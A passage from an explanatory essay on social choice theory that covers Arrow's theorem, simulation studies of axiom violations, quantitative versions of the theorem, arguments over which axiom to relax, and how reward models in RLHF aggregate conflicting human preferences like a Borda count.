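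- **Several seats.** STV aims to choose a group that represents different parts of the electorate, not to rank everyone. To score it, Sana and colleagues listed the winners in order of election and put the eliminated candidates at the bottom. They point out that stability and agreement with majorities can conflict with giving minorities a share of the seats.
- **Incentives.** People voted under STV. Under Borda, they would have had reason to push strong rivals down their ballots.

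Borda doesn't maximise even the unanimity score. Sana and colleagues prove that deleting the smallest majority margins until no cycle remains, then ranking the candidates by the margins left, always does. For the committee, this method deletes C's narrow win over A and gives the ranking ABC, which scores 0.83 to Borda's 0.57.

### Counting violations in random elections

Another approach is to generate many profiles and count how often each rule breaks an axiom. *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions* (Dougherty and Heckelman, 2020) did this for three options. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) extended it to six options and up to 10,000 voters, with 10,000 simulated profiles for each case.

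To test IIA at a profile, they took each pair of options and generated 500 other profiles in which everyone ranked that pair as before. They counted a violation if the collective order of the pair changed in any of them. The table gives the share of profiles at which a rule broke IIA, weak Pareto or transitivity, with 100 voters and every possible tally of ballots equally likely. Ranked Pairs accepts majority wins from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle.

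| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 6 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 7% | 29% | 78% |
| Ranked Pairs | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Borda | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dougherty and Heckelman also found that pairwise majority broke the axioms least often, but they found fewer IIA violations than Pandit and Cutrone did for six of the other twelve rules. The gap is about 20 percentage points for two rules, including Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their number of head-to-head wins. Dougherty and Heckelman had concluded that Copeland's rule can't violate IIA when a majority of voters submit identical ballots. Pandit and Cutrone give a counterexample with two ABC voters and one BCA voter, where the result is ABC. If one ABC voter switches to CAB, all three options tie, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

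The table may make pairwise majority look far better than it is, because it compares different kinds of failure. Pairwise majority fails only when the actual ballots produce an intransitive result. Borda fails if any of the 500 imaginary profiles reverses a pair, however much voters would have to change their minds about other options. Borda therefore fails on nearly every profile with five candidates, yet in Renfrewshire removing candidates one at a time reversed only two of 30 pairs.

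How often a rule breaks an axiom also depends on the number of voters. With three options, pairwise majority produced an intransitive result at 4% of profiles with three voters but 24% with four, because an even number allows ties. A small committee can avoid many of these failures by having an odd number of members. Rules also break weak Pareto more often in small groups. With three voters and six options, plurality broke it at 63% of profiles. With at least ten voters, every rule in the study broke it less than 1% of the time, simply because unanimous preferences became rare.

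Random ballots are a poor guide to real ones. Pandit and Cutrone warn that other distributions of ballots may give different results. In the American elections that Holliday examined, one candidate almost always beat each of the others head-to-head.

Riker's critics have defended democracy against his reading of Arrow's theorem by pointing out that cycles are rare. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that this reply does not work even if cycles never occur. That dispute is about what it means for a law to express the people's will, so someone choosing a rule for a committee can still reasonably prefer one that seldom fails.

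### Rules that almost satisfy the axioms

Pairwise majority fails at 7% of random profiles, but Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out another method that keeps IIA and makes cycles extremely rare. With three options and strict rankings, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of the 6ⁿ possible profiles is bad, or about one in 363 million for the committee.

In 2002 the mathematician Gil Kalai proved that, for a large class of rules, a rule that rarely produces cycles must be close to a dictatorship. He assumed that each voter independently picks one of the six rankings of three options, all equally likely. The rule must satisfy IIA exactly and be balanced, meaning that each option in a pair is equally likely to win. Kalai showed that there is a constant K such that any such rule with a chance of a cycle below ε differs from some dictatorship on at most a share Kε of profiles.

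In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, Mossel (2009) removed the assumption of balance and allowed any number of options. Mossel proved that if a rule satisfies IIA and produces cycles rarely enough, it agrees at nearly all profiles with a rule that satisfies IIA and never produces a cycle. The threshold for "rarely enough" doesn't depend on the number of voters.

Mossel also listed all the rules that never produce a cycle. Each rule divides the options into blocks and always ranks the blocks in the same order. A block of three or more options has a dictator or reverse dictator, while any method can decide a block of two. One example is the committee that always puts A first because of a contract and votes on B and C. The list has to include such rules because a rule that almost always puts A first can avoid nearly all cycles without resembling a dictatorship.

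Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, found how the two quantities are related. For k options, a rule differs from one on Mossel's list at no more than a share ε of profiles if the chance of a cycle is at most

C × (ε/k²)³,

where C is a constant. The cube is the best possible power, apart from logarithmic factors. To guarantee half the difference, cycles must therefore be eight times rarer.

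These theorems give little practical guidance for a particular group, because C is extremely small. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011), which uses the same kind of result to study strategic voting, sometimes gets better bounds from a version without C. Mossel's version without C applies only when the chance of a cycle is below ε³/(36n³), with ε less than 1/324. For the committee, that is less than one in a trillion. A rule that produces a cycle at even one profile has a chance of at least one in 363 million, so for the committee the theorem covers only rules that never produce a cycle and adds nothing to Arrow's theorem.

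Mossel cites a related, more useful result that pairwise majority has the lowest chance of a cycle in large electorates among balanced rules that satisfy IIA and give no voter much influence. In Pandit and Cutrone's simulations with 10,000 voters, three options and every ranking equally likely, majority produced a cycle about 9% of the time. A designer who wants to treat voters and options fairly and keep IIA can't get that rate much lower on such ballots.

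A designer also cannot avoid the problem by always producing a ranking and breaking IIA only slightly. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) presents a version of the theorem, suggested by Noam Nisan, for rules of this kind. It measures how far a rule is from satisfying IIA by the chance that the collective order of A and B changes when we start from a random profile, keep each voter's order of A and B, and redraw the rest of every ballot.

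If that chance is tiny for every pair, we can replace the rule's result on each pair with the more likely result given how voters rank that pair. The new rule satisfies IIA exactly and rarely differs from the original, so it rarely produces a cycle. By Mossel's theorem, it must be close to a rule on the list, and so must the original. The Borda count isn't close to any rule on the list, and its violations aren't rare. With three options and a large electorate, the score differences between A and B before and after the redraw have a correlation of 8/9, so the chance that the order of A and B changes is arccos(8/9)/π, or about 15%.

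All these results depend on how people vote. Mossel's theorem also holds, with weaker guarantees, when some rankings are more common than others. It still requires that people vote independently, that every ranking is possible, and that each ranking is as likely as its reverse. Single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings, so the theorem no longer applies, and pairwise majority can avoid cycles without resembling a dictatorship. A designer who hopes that violations will be rare therefore needs evidence about the voters, such as ballots from their past elections.

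## Choosing an axiom to relax and defending the choice

Past ballots can show how often a rule is likely to break an axiom, but not how much that matters. So a designer has to argue for which axiom to relax, often to people who would have chosen a different one.

### Reasons that depend on the setting

Ingham distinguishes Arrow's theorem, a statement about abstract relations, from its applications, which include voting rules, definitions of the popular will, measures of poverty and the choice between scientific theories. An axiom can be reasonable in one application and unreasonable in another. If cycles are rare, for example, there is less reason to fear that majority voting will make a legislature unstable, because that fear depends on how likely cycles are.

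Before relaxing IIA, it helps to see what it protects. Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*, gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 51 rank the options ABC, 35 CBA and 14 BCA. A beats both rivals head to head, but B wins the Borda count by 114 points to 102. Keeping IIA and using pairwise majority protects the 51 from losing because of where people rank C, while Borda protects the 49 who rank A last. Pairwise majority seems right for a club electing a treasurer, but Borda has more appeal in a town where the same 51 people would otherwise win every vote.

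A rule that breaks an axiom may still pick the same winner as its rivals, so it matters how often they disagree. *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods* (Regenwetter et al., 2007) applied Condorcet's method, Borda and plurality to four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates, and found that the three largely agreed. An association with similar voters could reasonably choose the method that is easiest to run.

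A rare failure can still do harm if someone can cause it. On the committee of eleven, who can cause it depends on which rule is chosen.

| Rule | Who could exploit it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes in sequence | The chair | Control of the order |
| Borda count | Voters, or whoever nominates options | A good guess at the other ballots, or a near copy of their favourite |
| Quota of eight votes | Any four members who like the status quo | Agreement among themselves |
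| VCG payments | Two members acting together | A private deal |

A committee with a trustworthy chair and scheming members should worry more about the second row than the first.

People also have to understand what they are asked to accept. In *William Thomson*, an interview by Chun and Chambers (2021), the economist suggests asking whether "the man on the street" would understand the idea behind an axiom, and whether he would endorse it, at least in some circumstances. A rule can be easier or harder to understand than its axioms. Most people can add up Borda points, but few would follow modified IIA. Split Cycle takes longer to explain than the promise that a losing candidate like Nader won't spoil the election for Gore. New York's school match has a complicated algorithm, but the city can simply tell families to list schools in their true order.

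Thomson adds that designers should test their rules in practice. Some failures that worry theorists may hardly bother anyone, and people may care a great deal about failures that theorists dismissed as rare.

### What an impossibility proof can settle

Charles Plott wrote that when an impossibility theorem shows that several demands on collective decisions conflict, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly". Endriss and Schmidtlein quote this passage and contrast it with the view of the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, who warned against reading too much into technical results.

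The two positions are compatible. As Plott says, anyone who wanted all five of Arrow's axioms has to give one up, but the proof leaves open which one. Mongin also pointed out that a condition on rules and a rule are formally the same kind of object. A theorem that derives the Borda count from some axioms can therefore be used to argue for Borda or against one of the axioms. Maskin argues from the appeal of modified IIA to Borda. A committee that has just watched A's supporters win by nominating a near copy of A could instead reject modified IIA because it leads to Borda.

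Endriss and Schmidtlein give a small example of why an axiom's formal content isn't enough to justify it. With two voters and two options, Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency allow exactly the same rules, because the only possible majority is a unanimous one. Yet Pareto efficiency is about respecting unanimity and Condorcet consistency is about respecting majorities, and a person could have good reasons for only one of them.

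Thomson advises anyone who meets an impossibility to replace the axioms with weaker ones and see whether the impossibility persists. With Arrow's theorem, replacing weak Pareto with non-imposition gains nothing useful and allowing intransitive ties leads to oligarchies, but replacing IIA with modified IIA allows the Borda count, which real groups use. That is a good practical argument for relaxing IIA first, although someone who thinks IIA matters more than the other axioms can still prefer an oligarchy or a narrower domain.

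Thomson (2023), in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, thinks the purpose of axiomatic work is to find out what axioms imply in combination and how they trade off, not mainly to characterise particular rules, as is commonly believed. He also advises researchers to begin with the properties they care about. This helps anyone defending a rule avoid adding an axiom only because it excludes rival rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that most theorists now share this interest in trade-offs and have moved beyond early negative readings of Arrow.

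### Whether there is a popular will

Riker's reading of Arrow's theorem was one of the most negative. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, divides it into two arguments. The first is that an election has no popular will to find, because different voting methods can produce different results from the same preferences and nobody can test which is correct without already relying on some method. The second is that voters and agenda-setters can manipulate every method, so even people who agreed to call the Borda winner the popular will could not tell whether the ballots were honest.

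Riker concluded that elections serve only to remove bad officials. One objection is that officials have little reason to behave well if election results are arbitrary. Dowding answers that Riker did not mean "random" by "arbitrary", and that it is enough for bad politicians to be more likely to lose than good ones. Mackie thinks such a link between performance and results supports the populist view that Riker rejected, but Dowding doesn't see why it would.

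Mackie recalls an expert on China telling him in graduate school that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, so China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. That is a poor use of the theorem, since a dictatorship breaks one of its axioms too. Mackie's main replies to Riker are that nobody has adequately justified IIA, and that almost all the historical cycles Riker and others described rest on factual errors.

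Ingham defends a conclusion close to Riker's, without assuming that cycles ever happen, by rejecting the principle that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. Suppose an electorate has the committee's preferences, the voters are decent and well informed, the campaign is fair, and an accurate Borda count elects B. If "the people prefer" means that a majority prefers, B is illegitimate under this principle, because a majority prefers A. But A and C would be illegitimate too, and Ingham finds it implausible that a faultless election could have no legitimate winner. The improbability of the case doesn't matter, because the principle is supposed to explain what legitimacy is.

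Saying that the people have no will in such a case doesn't help to defend the principle, because none of the results would then express their will. Another option is to define the popular will by the Borda count, which always has a winner. Ingham doubts that this would still define the popular will, since the people's preference between A and B could then change without any individual changing their mind about A and B.

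This is a better argument for IIA than Arrow's story of the dead candidate, but it applies to the concept of the popular will, not to a voting rule. Ingham acknowledges that it doesn't affect people who think the popular will depends on more than rankings. Someone who thinks it includes how strongly people feel can accept the argument and still want voters to grade the candidates. The safest course for a designer is to avoid claiming that a rule reveals what the people want. The Borda count is easier to defend as a way of protecting large minorities.

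### What voting theorists and other people choose

In the summer of 2010, specialists in voting procedures at a workshop in Normandy voted on which procedure was best, as Laslier (2012) reports in *And the Loser Is… Plurality Voting*. They could approve of as many of the 18 rules as they liked. Approval voting won with the support of 15 of the 22 voters, followed by instant-runoff voting with ten. Nobody approved of plurality, although it is one of the most widely used rules in the world.

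The rejection of plurality is the more informative result, because the participants otherwise disagreed. Approval voting's win is weaker evidence, because the voters were a small group who happened to attend one workshop, and they chose the winner by approval voting.

Outside such workshops, people seem to care more about simplicity. *Three Social Choice Rules* (Vlăducu, 2017) compared attitudes to plurality, approval voting and the Borda count in a laboratory experiment with 87 participants. Participants tended to prefer simple procedures, and Vlăducu concluded that people would need more information about the benefits of approval voting and Borda before either could work in mass elections. The preference is hard to interpret because the simplest rule is also the one people already know, so it may partly reflect status quo bias, which the experiment also examined.

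Asking people directly about something as abstract as IIA is difficult, but experimenters can show them the rankings of an imaginary group and ask which option it should choose. In experiments like this, many people favour a compromise over the option that a bare majority prefers. In Mackie's example, they would choose B. People's wider values matter too, since egalitarians are more inclined to choose a rule that has distributed money more evenly. So the public doesn't seem firmly attached to IIA, though an axiom few people endorse could still protect them from something they haven't thought of.

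### Starting from the axioms

A group can also argue about axioms one decision at a time. *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) describes a program that takes a set of ballots, a proposed outcome and a list of axioms. It looks for a few axioms that together force the outcome and a minimal set of steps that shows why. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the chosen axioms, since contradictory axioms could justify any outcome.

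The committee's profile shows how this works. Suppose someone wants to justify electing A.

1. Take two voters from each bloc. These six hold ABC, BCA and CAB in equal numbers, so if the rule treats voters alike and options alike, all three options must tie.
2. Of the other five voters, three rank A first. By the majority criterion, A wins among them.
3. Reinforcement says that if two groups voting separately have winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups vote together. A is the only winner in both groups, so A wins.

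Plurality satisfies all of these axioms, so the justification is valid. Replacing the majority criterion in step 2 with Condorcet consistency would not work, even though A also beats each rival by 3 to 2 among the five. No rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and reinforcement. If six different voters join the five, two each with ACB, CBA and BAC, these six also produce a three-way tie, so by reinforcement A should still win. But B now beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires B to win.

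Other axioms justify B. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that only the Borda count satisfies neutrality and reinforcement, makes a lone voter's favourite win, and declares a tie among all options when every pairwise vote is tied. Anyone who accepts these conditions must accept B. Members can't use the program to choose between A and B, but they can now argue about the majority criterion or how to treat tied votes instead of about the candidates.

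In *Voting by Axioms*, Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023) go further and do without a fixed voting rule. For each set of ballots, their method looks for the most appealing set of axioms that leaves only one possible decision. A group can therefore keep an axiom in general and set it aside only where it conflicts with others the group values more. But decisions based on different axioms may be inconsistent with one another, so members might find it hard to predict how their ballots will count.

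Somebody also has to say which axioms are most appealing. If members rank the axioms differently, they need a way to combine those rankings, which is the same problem Arrow's theorem addresses.

The same regress arises when a group votes on how to vote. Suppose the committee is choosing among three rules, and everyone already knows how each bloc ranks the options. Plurality elects A, Borda elects B, and a majority vote between A and B, with the winner then facing C, elects C. Members who care only about the result will rank the rules as they rank the options, so the vote on rules produces the same majority cycle. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat options alike and respect unanimity, only a dictatorship always selects itself when people rank rules by the options they elect.

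If a group chooses its rule before anyone knows the options, members can't tell which rule will favour them, so they have to think about what the axioms protect. This works less well for permanent factions, because they can still guess. A minority that expects to lose most votes, for example, will want vetoes whatever the options turn out to be.

### Combining human judgments to train language models

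Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, use the answers to fit a reward model that gives every response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. When people disagree, fitting the reward model also combines their preferences.

The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a person prefers x to y with probability

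1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r(x) and r(y) are the scores. Suppose A, B and C are three responses and each committee member compares every pair once, which gives 33 answers. The scores that fit best make each response's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. A has 7 + 5 = 12 wins, B has 4 + 9 = 13 and C has 2 + 6 = 8. These are the Borda scores. Since a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, the order is BAC.

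If C's score is set to 0, the best fit gives A a score of about 0.50 and B about 0.62. The model predicts that 53% of people prefer B to A, but only 36% of the committee do. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that this link with the Borda count holds generally. They suggest estimating a range of scores for each response so that developers can see where people disagree.

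The fitted order is always a ranking, and in this simple setting it satisfies weak Pareto, but it breaks IIA just as Borda does. Adding a near copy of A can put A ahead of B. The order also depends on which pairs people see. If the developer collects twice as many answers about A and B as about every other pair, A has 19 wins to B's 17 and moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer, unlike a voter, can change the result this way, perhaps without noticing.

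Researchers disagree about what to relax. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's and Sen's theorems to argue that no democratic procedure can align one model with everyone. Mishra recommends building models for narrower groups of users and requiring developers to disclose their voting rules. Disclosure would help regardless of the rule. Narrower groups help only if their members disagree less, since a group of eleven can still produce a majority cycle.

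*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should choose axioms that suit the task. One candidate is independence of clones, under which near copies of an option don't affect how the others do. This is much weaker than IIA and more useful here, because a language model can produce any number of almost identical responses. Split Cycle and maximal lotteries satisfy it, but the Borda count doesn't.

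*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) shows that the standard method of fitting a reward model can violate weak Pareto as well. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the responses, so some rankings are impossible. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the standard fit can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. The paper proposes a rule based on head-to-head wins that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority ranking whenever the model can express it. The violation is a strong objection to the standard method, because unanimity seems the last thing a developer should give up here.

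*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives up the single ranking instead. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) support a closely related method on different grounds. They compare the average satisfaction a training method achieves with the best possible average, and find that the lottery approach has a much better worst case than standard RLHF. Sana and colleagues note that the stability of these ways of combining preferences is still poorly understood.

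The choice requires no new data. A developer could use the same 33 answers to calculate Kemeny's ranking, Split Cycle's winner or the maximal lottery, which gives C a 3/11 chance of being selected.

There is a good case for the lottery in matters of taste, such as how formal a response should be. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so users already get varied answers, and someone who dislikes one can ask again. The case is much weaker if C is a response that most people find dangerous, because a model that answers millions of questions would give it often. A developer could exclude such responses before combining preferences, much as the committee could fix A's place in advance because of a contract. The developer would have to defend that exclusion separately, because it overrules everyone who ranked C first.
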